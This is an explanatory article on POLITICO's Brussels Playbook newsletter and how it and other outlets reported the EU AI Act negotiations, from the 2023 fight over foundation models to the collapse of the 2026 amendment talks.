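# POLITICO's Brussels Playbook and its reporting on the EU AI Act

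## What Brussels Playbook is and the law it covered

Brussels Playbook is a free email newsletter about European Union politics. POLITICO Europe, the Brussels-based edition of the American news organisation POLITICO, has published it every weekday morning since 2015. Officials, members of the European Parliament, lobbyists and other journalists read it to learn what is expected to happen in Brussels that day. Since the newsletter began, the EU has proposed, passed and amended the AI Act, its 2024 law on artificial intelligence, and POLITICO's reporters have followed the negotiations. Not all of their stories about the Act are Playbook stories, because POLITICO also has a technology desk and an expensive subscription service.

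### Origins and authors

Brussels Playbook was modelled on POLITICO's Washington newsletter, Playbook. It began in 2007, when Mike Allen, a co-founder of POLITICO, started sending his bosses a chatty memo about the day's events. According to *How Politico kicked off the editorial newsletter renaissance*, by the media journalist Simon Owens, which draws on a 2010 New York Times profile, Allen added presidential-campaign officials to the list, then White House staff and journalists from other outlets, and soon anyone who asked. Media companies' newsletters at that time did little more than link to articles on a website. Playbook's readers could read the whole newsletter in their inbox, and it had a recognisable author who liked dropping names and publishing "scooplets", very small exclusives. Advertisers bought space inside the text.

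POLITICO brought the format to Europe through a joint venture with Axel Springer, the German publisher of the newspapers Bild and Die Welt. The two companies announced the venture in September 2014, bought the Brussels newspaper European Voice that December and launched in April 2015. On launch day, *Politico has come to Brussels*, a report by the Flemish public broadcaster VRT NWS, said the newsroom had 40 journalists and mainly targeted policymakers. Buying European Voice gave Playbook existing readers in Brussels. In a November 2015 review, *Exclusive blogger attacks Politico Europe*, Jon Worth called the old paper's database the backbone of POLITICO's email newsletters.

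In August 2021 Axel Springer agreed to buy all of POLITICO, including the half of the European venture it did not yet own, for about $1 billion. Both big fights over the AI Act, in 2023 and in 2025 and 2026, came after that purchase. In 2015 Worth thought that POLITICO Europe leaned to the right and that its coverage of the Greek bailout was typical of a publication backed by Axel Springer. This was one blogger's judgement of the outlet as a whole, informed by replies on social media and some confidential emails. It is not evidence about the outlet's coverage of a technology law eight years later.

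Ryan Heath, an Australian, wrote Playbook for its first three years. Gideon Lewis-Kraus profiled the new outlet for The Guardian about six weeks after the launch, and an excerpt on the site Longreads has Heath getting up at 4.30 each morning to finish the day's edition. Heath kept roughly to Allen's model but wrote in a more playful, conspiratorial voice. One early item concerned the Finnish government's new programme, whose official title was a promise of a "land of solutions". Many reporters had missed the Finns' regular sauna briefing because they were waiting outside a dinner between the Commission president and the Greek prime minister, so Heath passed the full programme on to readers. A joke, some gossip about the press corps and an actual policy document fitted into a few lines. The people whom Worth canvassed complained often about factual errors elsewhere in POLITICO Europe, but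 none of them had a bad word for Playbook. (A commenter under the review did.)

Florian Eder took over in March 2018 and later became POLITICO's executive editor for Germany, as Talking Biz News reported. In September 2021 he was replaced by Suzanne Lynch, who came from The Irish Times, and Jakob Hanke Vela, who trained at Axel Springer's journalism academy. Lynch later moved to a sister newsletter, Global Playbook, according to a notice by Ahmed in Talking Biz News. *Handlesblatt hires Hanke Vela as Brussels bureau chief* (Roush, 2024) still listed Hanke Vela as Playbook's writer in October 2024, so he was on the newsletter throughout the 2023 negotiations on the AI Act. By November 2024 Eddy Wax was a co-author, according to POLITICO's notes to a podcast episode. In the spring of 2026 the names at the top of the email included Gerardo Fortuna and Nick Vinocur. Vinocur was one of POLITICO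 Europe's founding journalists and had been its policy editor.

### Inside an edition

RSS Parrot's *Brussels Playbook*, an automated relay of the newsletter's feed, preserves the opening lines of ten consecutive editions from 30 March to 10 April 2026, one for every weekday, including Good Friday and Easter Monday. The edition of Tuesday 31 March is typical. Its headline is "Europe shows up for Kyiv", followed by a plug for that morning's podcast about an EU energy warning and a €3.6 million meeting room. The author then greets readers: "HAPPY TUESDAY. This is Nick Vinocur." The lead item appears under a standing heading, "Driving the day", and begins with a phrase in capitals, a colon and the name of Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief. Heath's 2015 item on Finland also had a phrase in capitals followed by a colon.

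Shorter items in the same form follow the lead, and the email usually closes with an agenda of the day's meetings and some Brussels news, such as job moves and birthdays. Personnel news can also appear earlier. On 30 March, an item on the appointment of POLITICO's new editor-in-chief came before anything about the EU. Sponsors have been named in the headline. The edition of 12 March 2018 was "presented by EPP Group", the centre-right group in the European Parliament, and its first subject was a controversy in that Parliament.

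Much of this material comes from public statements and other journalists' reporting. The Easter Monday edition, for example, opened by setting the Pope's call for peace beside a threatening post by Donald Trump, both public statements available to any outlet. Harry Cooper, then Playbook's deputy, explained the method to students in Maastricht in October 2016. *Shining a Light on the Mess* (2016), an account of the talk published by CERiM, the university's European research centre, records his description of the newsletter as a digest that draws on numerous national media outlets across the EU. POLITICO's reporters also compare official statements in Brussels with national media reports and with information that people with access to classified documents send them privately. An item based on such private information may be original reporting, but an item that summarises a Spanish newspaper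 or a POLITICO colleague's story relays someone else's work.

None of the ten headlines from the spring of 2026 concerned technology. Seven were about the war in Iran, the Strait of Hormuz or the resulting energy shock, two were about Hungary and one was about Ukraine. They ran only weeks before the Parliament and the national governments struck a deal to amend the AI Act. Any of these emails could easily have included an item on AI further down, since the headlines give only the lead story. But Playbook is a general political newsletter, where coverage of a technology law competes for space with coverage of wars and elections.

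### The newsletter and the rest of POLITICO

POLITICO covers the detail of lawmaking mainly in POLITICO Pro, a subscription service it brought to Europe in September 2015. Pro sells news alerts, analysis and specialised newsletters to companies, government agencies and other organisations that need to track policy, and technology is one of its subject areas. Subscriptions started at about €7,000 a year in 2018, while Playbook is free to anyone who signs up. On the German Marshall Fund's *Digital Media Partnership* page, POLITICO describes Playbook as a briefing on what is "driving the day", sent at 7am each weekday, and Pro as a way to follow policy developments in real time.

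This division affects what non-subscribers can learn. Worth, who could not afford Pro, thought the free parts of POLITICO Europe lacked the policy focus of European Voice. The gap between free and paid coverage is likely to be wide for a law like the AI Act, because a company's lawyers will pay to learn that one article of a draft has changed, while a general reader wants to hear that a large country has threatened to block the law.

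Some Pro content eventually "makes it over the wall" to the wider public, mostly through Playbook, according to *Politico Europe aims to become the continent's 'ESPN for politics'*. The article, published by the trade site Journalism.co.uk in early 2016, reported on a talk by Matthew Kaminski, POLITICO Europe's executive editor. A technology reporter might obtain a draft text in the afternoon and send an alert to Pro subscribers. Playbook could then tell everyone else about it the next morning. Readers who first saw the story in Playbook might well remember it as Playbook's, although the technology desk had obtained the news.

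That desk consists of the reporters and editors who cover digital policy, including Pieter Haeck. When talks on amending the AI Act broke down in the spring of 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, summarised the collapse from a story it credited to Haeck and POLITICO. It did not mention Playbook. In September 2026 POLITICO branded its technology coverage "Decoded by Politico". According to Roush (2026), in *Politico launches Decoded, a tech policy coverage initiative*, Decoded draws on nearly 50 journalists in Brussels, Washington, London and other capitals.

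The newsletter also has a podcast, the Brussels Playbook Podcast, which POLITICO announced on 2 February 2026 in a two-minute episode, *Introducing* (2026). The show notes for POLITICO's *Brussels Playbook Podcast* describe it as the newsletter's "audio extension". Zoya Sheftalovich, the chief EU correspondent, hosts episodes of under 15 minutes from Monday to Thursday, and Sarah Wheaton presents a longer one on Fridays. Newsletter authors appear as guests and co-hosts. For example, Vinocur and Sheftalovich co-hosted POLITICO's *Macron and Merz edge closer to a budget deal* (2026), an October episode that also covered the EU's plans for the Arctic. The podcast's episode list goes back to 2017 because the new show took over the feed of EU Confidential, a weekly interview show that Heath used to host. The daily podcast did not exist during the 2023 fight over the AI Act.

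### How the EU makes a law, and why drafts leak

Three institutions make EU laws. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes them. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, each decide what they want to change, and both must then approve an identical text. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Council settled its position in December 2022, and the Parliament followed in June 2023. The Act was one of many digital laws from those years. Meyers (2025), in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, places it in a "swathe" of initiatives that ranged from competition to online safety and cybersecurity.

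To resolve such differences, the institutions hold trilogues, meetings between small delegations from all three that are closed to the press and public. The decisive bargaining on most EU laws happens in these meetings. The Parliament sends its rapporteurs, the members in charge of the file, along with colleagues from other political groups. The country that holds the Council's six-month presidency negotiates for all the governments, and the Commission defends its proposal and offers compromises. They work from a table with four columns: the Commission's text, the Parliament's, the Council's and the agreed compromise. The result is provisional until the Parliament and the Council have each voted on it, but by then few people want to reopen it.

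Secrecy lets a negotiator float a concession without having to defend it the same evening to voters, lobbyists or an angry minister at home. But the talks are hard to keep secret because the people in the room cannot settle anything alone. The presidency has to keep the other 26 governments informed and the rapporteurs have to keep their political groups' support, so every new draft reaches a great many people. Political advisers also work closely on the details. In *The AI Act and the EU's digital competitiveness*, his slides for a talk on the law, Kai Zenner lists the AI Act among his key files as head of office to Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament.

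Anyone on such a distribution list who dislikes a compromise has a reason to send it to a journalist while there is still time to stop it. Others leak to test a reaction, or to show their own side that they are fighting. According to CERiM's account of Cooper's talk, policymakers use POLITICO's reporting to push ideas onto the agenda. A leaked draft can therefore be genuine but timed to suit the leaker. Sources can also become wary of reporters. Worth wrote in 2015 that Commission officials had given personal views at events and found them in POLITICO the next day as exclusives. Worth expected officials to start sending reporters to a spokesperson instead.

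### What the AI Act requires

The Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do. It bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring and systems that manipulate people into harming themselves. High-risk systems carry most of the law's duties. A system can count as high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device or a lift, or because of where people use it, for instance in hiring, education, credit scoring or policing. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, check the quality of the training data, keep records, make human oversight possible and show that the system complies before selling it. Lighter transparency rules require that chatbot users be told they are talking to a machine and that deepfakes be labelled. Most other software, such as spam filters, faces almost no new obligations.

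General-purpose AI models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT, fit poorly into this scheme because one model can serve thousands of uses, so the Act gives them separate rules. Their developers must prepare technical documentation for regulators and business customers and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which people called "foundation models" during most of the negotiations.

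Negotiators reached a provisional deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules start in stages. *Technical efforts underway to push AI Act across the finish line*, published by the law firm Bird & Bird before the final votes, listed them: the bans after six months, the duties for general-purpose models after 12, most other rules after 24 and some high-risk requirements after 36. The main high-risk rules would therefore have applied from August 2026, but the amendments of 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as lifts and toys. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #102* (2026) gave these new dates when the deal on the amendments was struck in May.

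## The 2023 fight over foundation models and the final trilogue

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy came out against binding rules for foundation models such as OpenAI's GPT-4. The European Parliament insisted on such rules, and for about four weeks the AI Act looked as if it might fail. Negotiators reached an understanding on foundation models during the first of two long sessions in December and agreed on the whole law late the next day.

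### Rules for the model or for its uses

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the lack of rules for foundation models in the Commission's proposal hard to ignore. Parliament added such rules in June 2023 in a new Article 28b. *AI Act at risk* (2023), a chronology by the law firm Taylor Wessing, traces the dispute back to that article. Under it, developers of any foundation model would have to look for foreseeable risks and reduce them, control the quality of their training data and document their work, regardless of how customers used the model. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had used.

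Spain, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023, wanted basic transparency rules for all developers of foundation models and strict rules only for developers of the most powerful, "high-impact" ones. The Council and Parliament made progress at a trilogue on 24 October and hoped to finish on 6 December, according to Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament*. On 7 November Spain added an enforcement plan, which Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) summarises. The Commission alone would investigate breaches of certain duties, on its own initiative or after a complaint, and could demand access to a model. High-impact models would also undergo adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

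Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* reports that France and Germany wanted the law to address the risk of a finished AI system, not the model inside it. There is a reasonable case for this, since the same model can write a birthday card or screen job applicants, and nobody can test it in advance for every use. But a small company that builds a recruitment tool on OpenAI's GPT-4 cannot inspect OpenAI's training data or fix a fault in the model. If OpenAI has no obligations under the law, the small company is responsible for a product it only partly controls. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for the rules, reports in *Save the EU AI Act* that its own Risto Uuk and Jaan Tallinn argued that leaving foundation models out would hurt start-ups.

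### The walkout of 10 November

The dispute escalated within three days of Spain's enforcement plan. On Thursday 9 November, France, Germany and Italy objected to the rules in the Council's telecommunications working party, where national officials go through digital laws line by line. The next day, officials from the three institutions met to work on the text, and Parliament's side walked out.

Luca Bertuzzi reported the breakdown for Euractiv, a Brussels news site, in *EU’s AI Act negotiations hit the brakes over foundation models*. He wrote that large countries had asked to retract the proposed approach altogether. Euractiv warned on 10 November that the entire law was at risk. Table.Media, a German briefing service, followed with *AI Act* (2023) on Monday 13 November.

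The best account from inside the room came from Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, who was on the side that walked out. Zenner said the following Wednesday that on the day of the walkout he would have given the law "maybe 0% or 10%" of a chance. The interview appeared in *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Zenner was one of the few people in the dispute who spoke under their own names. IAPP named two countries, France and Germany, as leading the objection, while Euractiv had already reported that Italy supported them.

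### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the larger companies

France and Germany each had a start-up to protect that hoped to compete with OpenAI. Mistral, in Paris, was only a few months old, while Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, had been building language models for longer. The two governments argued that strict rules would hold such companies back. Spain had also proposed removing the exemptions for open-source models, which was awkward for Mistral because it had released its first model for anyone to download.

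Mistral's lobbying involved Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister until 2022 and now advised the company. The Fortune article *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) described his role. O told Sifted, a start-up news site, that the Act could kill Mistral, according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*, which mistakenly called him the company's chief executive. Lawyers at Taylor Wessing attributed the governments' change of position to pressure from domestic AI companies.

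Larger companies wanted much the same thing. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), a campaign group's report based on internal documents and lobbying data, accused Big Tech of using privileged access to senior policymakers to weaken the rules on foundation models. Apple, Google, Ericsson and SAP signed a letter backing the three governments and asking the EU not to regulate AI companies out of existence before they could grow, though Apple and Google did not obviously face that danger. This does not prove that a company wrote any government's position, but the start-ups' complaints were useful to much richer firms, because an exemption for foundation models would have covered OpenAI as well as Mistral.

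### One leaked paper and its readers

The three governments then set out their position in a "non-paper", the Brussels term for an informal document with no official status. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have to sign up to a code and publish information about their models, including how they had tested them for safety. The EU could introduce sanctions only after systematic breaches of the codes and a proper study of what had gone wrong. The governments objected to "un-tested norms" and insisted that the Act regulate the application of AI and "not the technology as such".

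A developer that ignored the code would have faced no penalties, only bad publicity and the prospect of a stricter law some years later, so the word "mandatory" meant little in this plan. The governments' better argument was that technical standards can keep up with a fast-changing technology more easily than a statute can. This supports keeping technical detail out of the law, but it hardly supports having no penalties.

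The paper shows how a leak spreads in Brussels. France, Germany and Italy circulated it on Saturday 18 November, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Reuters reported the agreement that day from a copy it had seen. Euractiv (2023) followed on Sunday with the details about sanctions, also from a copy. Table.Media had the paper on Monday. Briganti (2023) quoted it in *Uphill road in negotiations on European AI rules* for the Italian news agency ANSA on 23 November.

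POLITICO also obtained the paper, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a summary of its reporting by the Ukrainian news agency UNN. On 24 November, Don't Spy EU, an Italian-based campaign against AI surveillance, called the paper "a document leaked by Politico" in *Italy sides up with France and Germany against the AI Act*. Several newsrooms had the paper, and Reuters and Euractiv had published their stories the weekend before, so the campaign's description could mislead readers into thinking it was POLITICO's scoop. Neither UNN nor the campaign gave the date of POLITICO's first report.

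The negotiators' next steps are hard to credit to the press, because they were already scheduled when Euractiv's story came out. The story mentioned a working-party discussion on Tuesday 21 November and, on the same day, an internal meeting of MEPs followed by a dinner with the Spanish presidency and the Commission. The other governments did not depend on the press for the paper, since its authors had circulated it. Publication mattered more to people outside the talks. Don't Spy EU and five other non-profits wrote to the Italian government and parliament, and to Italy's representatives in Brussels, asking Italy to drop the proposal. Two business federations, France's Medef and Germany's BDI, wrote to legislators in support of it.

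### POLITICO's "power grab" story

POLITICO's technology desk presented the story as one about power. According to GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag*, POLITICO suggested that a "power grab" by the three countries could end progress on the Act. GZERO also quotes a member of the Parliament as telling POLITICO, "This is a declaration of war."

Euractiv had printed the same sentence on 19 November, but attributed it to an unnamed "parliament official", a term that usually means a member of staff and not an elected politician. One person may have used the line with two reporters, or GZERO may have mixed up two articles. Euractiv's version is safer to rely on because Euractiv was reporting its own conversation, while GZERO was summarising someone else's. Either way, the quotation is evidence of one person's anger, not of two separate reactions from Parliament.

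The charge of a power grab was also a little unfair. Governments are entitled to oppose a text in the Council, even late in the negotiations. GZERO quoted Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, who thought the three could form a blocking minority. Together they had nearly half of the EU's population, well over the 35% needed to block a text, but the voting rules also require a fourth government. MEPs had better grounds to complain about the timing. Their negotiators had made progress on a graded system in October, and the three governments were now asking to start again with less than a month left.

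POLITICO's phrase "power grab" would lead readers to ask whether big countries were bullying everyone else. Euractiv's headline instead used "mandatory self-regulation", which raised the duller but more useful question of whether a code without penalties would work.

### The search for a compromise

The Commission tried to rescue the talks with a text that kept the tiers but weakened the duties overall, in Taylor Wessing's judgement. The text satisfied few people. The policy news service Digital Watch noted concerns that the largest models would escape proper regulation under either the Commission's text or the three governments' paper. The Future of Life Institute published a table comparing the proposals on safety duties, monitoring of computing power, oversight, codes of conduct and information sharing. Its newsletter said that POLITICO had quoted its work.

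In Parliament, Voss rejected the three-country plan even though he belongs to the centre-right EPP and comes from Germany, one of the countries behind it. Meyer reported his opposition on 27 November. Negotiators met again that day but made no progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Six people with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that the impasse threatened the whole law, as PYMNTS's *EU legislation faces roadblock as generative AI sparks controversy* relayed.

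Spain revised its proposal and put it to the 27 governments' ambassadors for discussion on Friday 1 December. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* explained before the meeting that France, Germany and Italy still did not support the presidency's approach. The ambassadors also faced a separate dispute over police use of AI, including facial recognition. IAPP's *European Council presidency circulates AI Act compromise text for law enforcement* relayed a Euractiv report that they would discuss part of the text on 24 November and foundation models on 1 December. The policing dispute nearly stopped the deal in December, though most of the press attention in November had gone to foundation models.

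### Thirty-seven hours in December

The final trilogue began at 3pm on Wednesday 6 December. Carme Artigas, Spain's chief negotiator, was confident, while the German and French digital ministers stressed how much work remained, according to Table.Media's *Trilogue on the AI Act* (2023). The talks were still running when Table.Media went to press at 5.30am the next day. Participants were calling the talks an "ultramarathon", and Parliament's side expected an adjournment.

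Negotiators adjourned early on Thursday afternoon, after 22 hours. Newman and Clark (2023) reported the news on the specialist service MLex at 1.40pm London time, in *Talks on EU's AI Act fail, negotiators vow to resume tomorrow*. At some point a Council web page wrongly announced a deal, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*. Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge, posted that there had been "lots of progress". Liboreiro (2023) reported for Euronews that the talks had failed, in *Marathon talks in Brussels fail to reach deal on EU AI Act*.

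Both descriptions were defensible because the negotiators had settled only some chapters. Eunews (2023) reported an agreement in principle on foundation models, starting with transparency duties, and identified police use of AI as the real obstacle. apDC's *AI Act, Product Liability Directive, Platform Workers’ Rulebook reach political agreement* (2023), a weekly brief that draws on Euractiv's reporting and was reposted by a Portuguese consumer-law blog, gives the same account and adds that the first session also closed the parts on open source and governance. Officials called for a break once it was clear that Spain's proposal on law enforcement would not get a majority. Table.Media's *Trilogue on AI Act goes into extra time* (2023) reported that one participant told reporters nothing was left to resolve, while another vehemently denied it.

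Breton wanted the talks to resume on Friday. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that he feared a long break over the weekend would give lobbyists more time to weigh in. Bloomberg's *Europe Puts Stake in the Ground With First Pact to Regulate AI* (2023) also describes negotiators dozing off in their chairs and using a coffee machine until it broke. They reached a deal shortly before midnight on Friday 8 December, after more than 37 hours of talks by Agence Europe's count. In *The European AI Act is here!*, Breton (2023) praised the "ultramarathon" as a sign of a vibrant democracy.

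### The two tiers in the final law

The negotiators kept binding duties and the tiers. The duties to test models and report incidents apply only to models that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Very few models had probably passed that threshold in December 2023, and GPT-4 was the obvious candidate.

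Parliament and Spain therefore won the main argument, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #29* noted that the deal covered foundation models despite the start-ups' lobbying. But France, Germany and Italy won some concessions. The high threshold spared young companies the heaviest duties for the time being, and open-source developers got some exemptions. Codes also survived, but they now support legal duties backed by fines. A developer can follow a "code of practice" to show that it complies.

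The compromise also has weaknesses. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the deal, points out that a highly capable model and one that poses a systemic risk are not necessarily the same. It also warns that the benchmarks for sorting models are uncertain and that supervising advanced models will take substantial resources. The number of arithmetic operations used to train a model is easy to check, but it is only an indirect measure of the harm the model could cause.

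The dispute was not fully settled in December. Genna (2024), in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, describes uncertainty that lasted until the ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024. The two tiers remained after the 2026 amendments. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in a version updated in October 2026, still describes a law that regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The three governments had tried to keep the capability-based rules out.

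### What each outlet added

Bertuzzi has the best claim to have led the coverage. IAPP called him "a window into the process" for his persistent reporting for Euractiv, and its staff relied on that reporting during the talks. He covered the walkout, and Euractiv had the joint paper within a day of its circulation. Agence Europe was drier, but it reported which officials were meeting, when and with what text. Table.Media had the joint paper and sources at the December talks. Reuters reported on the paper early and had several sources describing the impasse.

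TIME had covered the lobbying through freedom of information requests. In June 2023 it published documents it had obtained from the Commission on OpenAI's contacts with EU officials. Such requests are slower than leaks, but negotiators don't choose when the documents come out.

POLITICO reported on the joint paper, published the "power grab" story and, after the deal, interviewed Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators. The interview, *Inside the EU's tense AI negotiations*, ran on its technology podcast, POLITICO Tech, not in Playbook. GZERO, UNN, Don't Spy EU and the Future of Life Institute all credited POLITICO for its coverage without mentioning the newsletter. Those credits don't show that Playbook broke any of this news, or that it ignored the dispute. A morning email for people who work in EU politics had good reason to mention a walkout by Parliament, and other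 outlets rarely credit a newsletter for a short item about news they already have.

The December talks were badly timed for Playbook. Its usual 7am email on Thursday 7 December would have gone out about six hours before the talks paused, and Friday's before they resumed. The deal was reached late on Friday, so the next regular edition was due on Monday 11 December. By then Breton's statement was more than two days old, and Bloomberg had already reported the story of the coffee machine.

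## The fight over simplifying the AI Act, 2025 and 2026

Less than a year after the AI Act entered into force, national ministers began asking the Commission to postpone the Act's high-risk rules. The Commission refused in July 2025 but proposed a delay that November, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Parliament and the Council adopted the package in June 2026, after one round of talks collapsed over AI in industrial products.

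### Calls to stop the clock

The case for a delay rested on technical standards. The Act sets out the duties for high-risk systems in general terms, and standards turn them into checks that an engineer can carry out. The European standards bodies, CEN and Cenelec, were running late, so companies faced an August 2026 deadline without knowing exactly what they had to do.

Early political pressure came from Germany, where the parties negotiating a new coalition wanted to make the Act more "innovation-friendly", according to a memo leaked to Euractiv and described in March in Sifted's *German startups rally behind new government’s bid to water down AI Act* (2025). In May, MLex reported that the Commission was considering a "stop-the-clock" measure, which would delay some of the rules. Poland, which then held the Council presidency, promoted the idea at a ministers' meeting in Luxembourg on 6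 June, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, said that day that "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act". PYMNTS took the quotation from POLITICO, but no outlet had the remark exclusively. Agence Europe also covered it, as did Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU’s Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act*. Luca Bertuzzi, who had led Euractiv's coverage in 2023, had since moved to MLex.

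POLITICO's *Swedish PM calls for a pause of the EU’s AI rules* (Haeck, 2025) reported Ulf Kristersson's intervention on 23 June. Kristersson had told the Swedish parliament that it was "confusing" to bring the Act into force without common standards, according to Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act*, which drew on POLITICO's coverage.

POLITICO then interviewed Virkkunen, who said the Commission would decide on a delay by the end of August, depending on whether the standards were ready. Out-Law News reported the interview alongside a letter from business leaders asking for a two-year "clock-stop". At a European Commission press briefing the same week, a reporter asked the spokesperson to comment on what Virkkunen had told POLITICO. The interview had a small, verifiable influence on events by giving other journalists something to ask the Commission about.

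Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier ruled out a delay on 4 July, saying "There is no stop the clock, there is no grace period," according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. Governments kept pushing for changes. Denmark's digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, whose country had taken over the Council presidency, defended a pause in October, according to Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*. In Bluesky posts that month summarising his MLex stories, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Netherlands preferred simplification to delay, and that Germany's digital ministry wanted a one-year postponement, fewer high-risk categories and an end to the fundamental rights assessments that some users of high-risk systems must carry out.

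### Two leaked drafts

The Commission was preparing two laws for 19 November, one to amend the AI Act and the other the EU's data and privacy laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Journalists obtained drafts of both early that month, and later accounts often treat them as a single leak.

MLex has the best claim to having reported the leaked AI draft first. In *Planned EU AI Act changes to include centralized enforcement, regulatory tweaks*, time-stamped 10.25am GMT on Thursday 6 November, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that MLex had obtained the text. Two minutes later Bertuzzi posted: "LEAK: I got my hands on the digital omnibus on AI."

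It is harder to say who should get credit for the privacy draft. O'Shea (2025) wrote in *EC accused of bowing to US pressure on AI Act amendments* on 13 November that POLITICO had leaked the proposed reforms the week before. A news item from the CDP Institute also says that POLITICO had seen a draft. But MLex had already reported one of the main privacy ideas on 4 November, which was to let companies train AI on personal data by claiming a "legitimate interest". Roccia, in *A view from Brussels*, credited "several news outlets" with sharing the two drafts. O'Shea and the CDP Institute named POLITICO as a whole, so neither supports calling the leak a Playbook scoop.

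The AI draft would have given the Commission's AI Office more power to enforce the Act, and MLex reported that the office wanted 53 more staff. The draft would also have ended companies' duty to teach their staff about AI and extended some privileges for small firms to medium-sized ones. CMS's *LEAKED* (2025), a law firm's summary, adds that companies with generative AI systems already on sale would not have faced penalties until August 2027 for failing to mark the systems' output as artificial.

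The leaked draft did not postpone the high-risk rules, however. Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported on 10 November that it contained no "stop-the-clock" for the AI Act. Three days earlier, Regnier had told Fortune (2025) that the Commission was still considering options and had taken no formal decision. The proposal published on 19 November did include a delay, which was its most important element. The high-risk rules would start up to 16 months late, with the exact date depending on when standards were ready, as Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) explains.

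### Parliament's vote and the machinery question

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 13 March 2026. The Parliament followed on 26 March, by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions, according to Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026). MEPs replaced the Commission's movable deadline with fixed dates. They also added a ban on "nudifier" systems, which make sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* notes an exception for systems with effective safeguards.

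Critics had a good argument against the delay. The high-risk rules do not apply retroactively, as Soares (2026) pointed out in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, so a company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027, a month before the new deadline, might never have to meet them for that product. Under the original timetable, the same tool would have had to comply from the start.

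The two institutions largely agreed on the dates but disagreed about AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Act lists those safety laws in an annex with two sections. Products under Section A, such as toys and medical devices, must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. For products under Section B, such as cars and aircraft, most of the Act does not apply directly, and the EU must write the requirements into each sector's own rules. The Parliament wanted to move laws from Section A to Section B.

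German industry had asked for this. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* quotes a Siemens spokesperson who told POLITICO that the reform had to deliver on its promise of "stopping double regulation". Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the EU's rules a "corset" on industrial AI. Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules* reports a milder request from ten countries, including Germany, France and Poland, to clarify how the Act overlaps with machinery law.

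The complaint about double regulation is fair if two authorities check the same machine for the same fault. But older safety laws were mostly written for hardware and may not cover faults in training data. If a product moves to Section B before its sector's rules cover such faults, they may go unchecked.

On 21 April, a week before what negotiators hoped would be the final trilogue, POLITICO reported on the dispute over which the talks would fail, in a story headlined "Germany faces resistance in push to weaken AI rules".

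### The collapse of 28 April

The trilogue began on Tuesday 28 April and broke down after 12 hours, at about 2am on Wednesday. An official from Cyprus, which held the Council presidency, said, "It was not possible to reach an agreement with the European Parliament" (The Next Web, *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes*, 2026).

Pieter Haeck's account for POLITICO, which the Future of Life Institute summarised, gave more detail about who had blocked what. The main sticking point was the requirements for machinery and medical devices. Parliament's centre-right, supported by Germany, wanted to leave such products to the laws of their own sectors. Several other governments and the centre-left opposed this. Germany's position therefore had its strongest support in Parliament, while the Council, where Germany has a seat, resisted it. The Cypriot official's statement did not indicate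 any of this.

Euractiv's Maximilian Henning found a further split inside the German government. A day before the talks, the Social Democrats in Germany's parliament, Merz's coalition partners, had sent their colleagues in Brussels a letter marked "VERY URGENT!". They warned that the changes would leave gaps in protection and help foreign companies more than European ones. Readers needed both Haeck's story and Henning's to see how weak Merz's position was.

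The outlets gave different impressions of what would happen next. POLITICO, citing diplomats and EU officials, reported an open-ended postponement, according to heise online's *Blockade in Brussels*. On the morning of the collapse, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in MLex's *EU policymakers fall short of agreeing on AI Act amendments* that negotiators expected to meet again in about two weeks. Both reports could be true, since officials may have had a rough plan but no fixed date. But MLex's report was the better guide for a company deciding whether to prepare for August, because the negotiators struck a deal eight days later.

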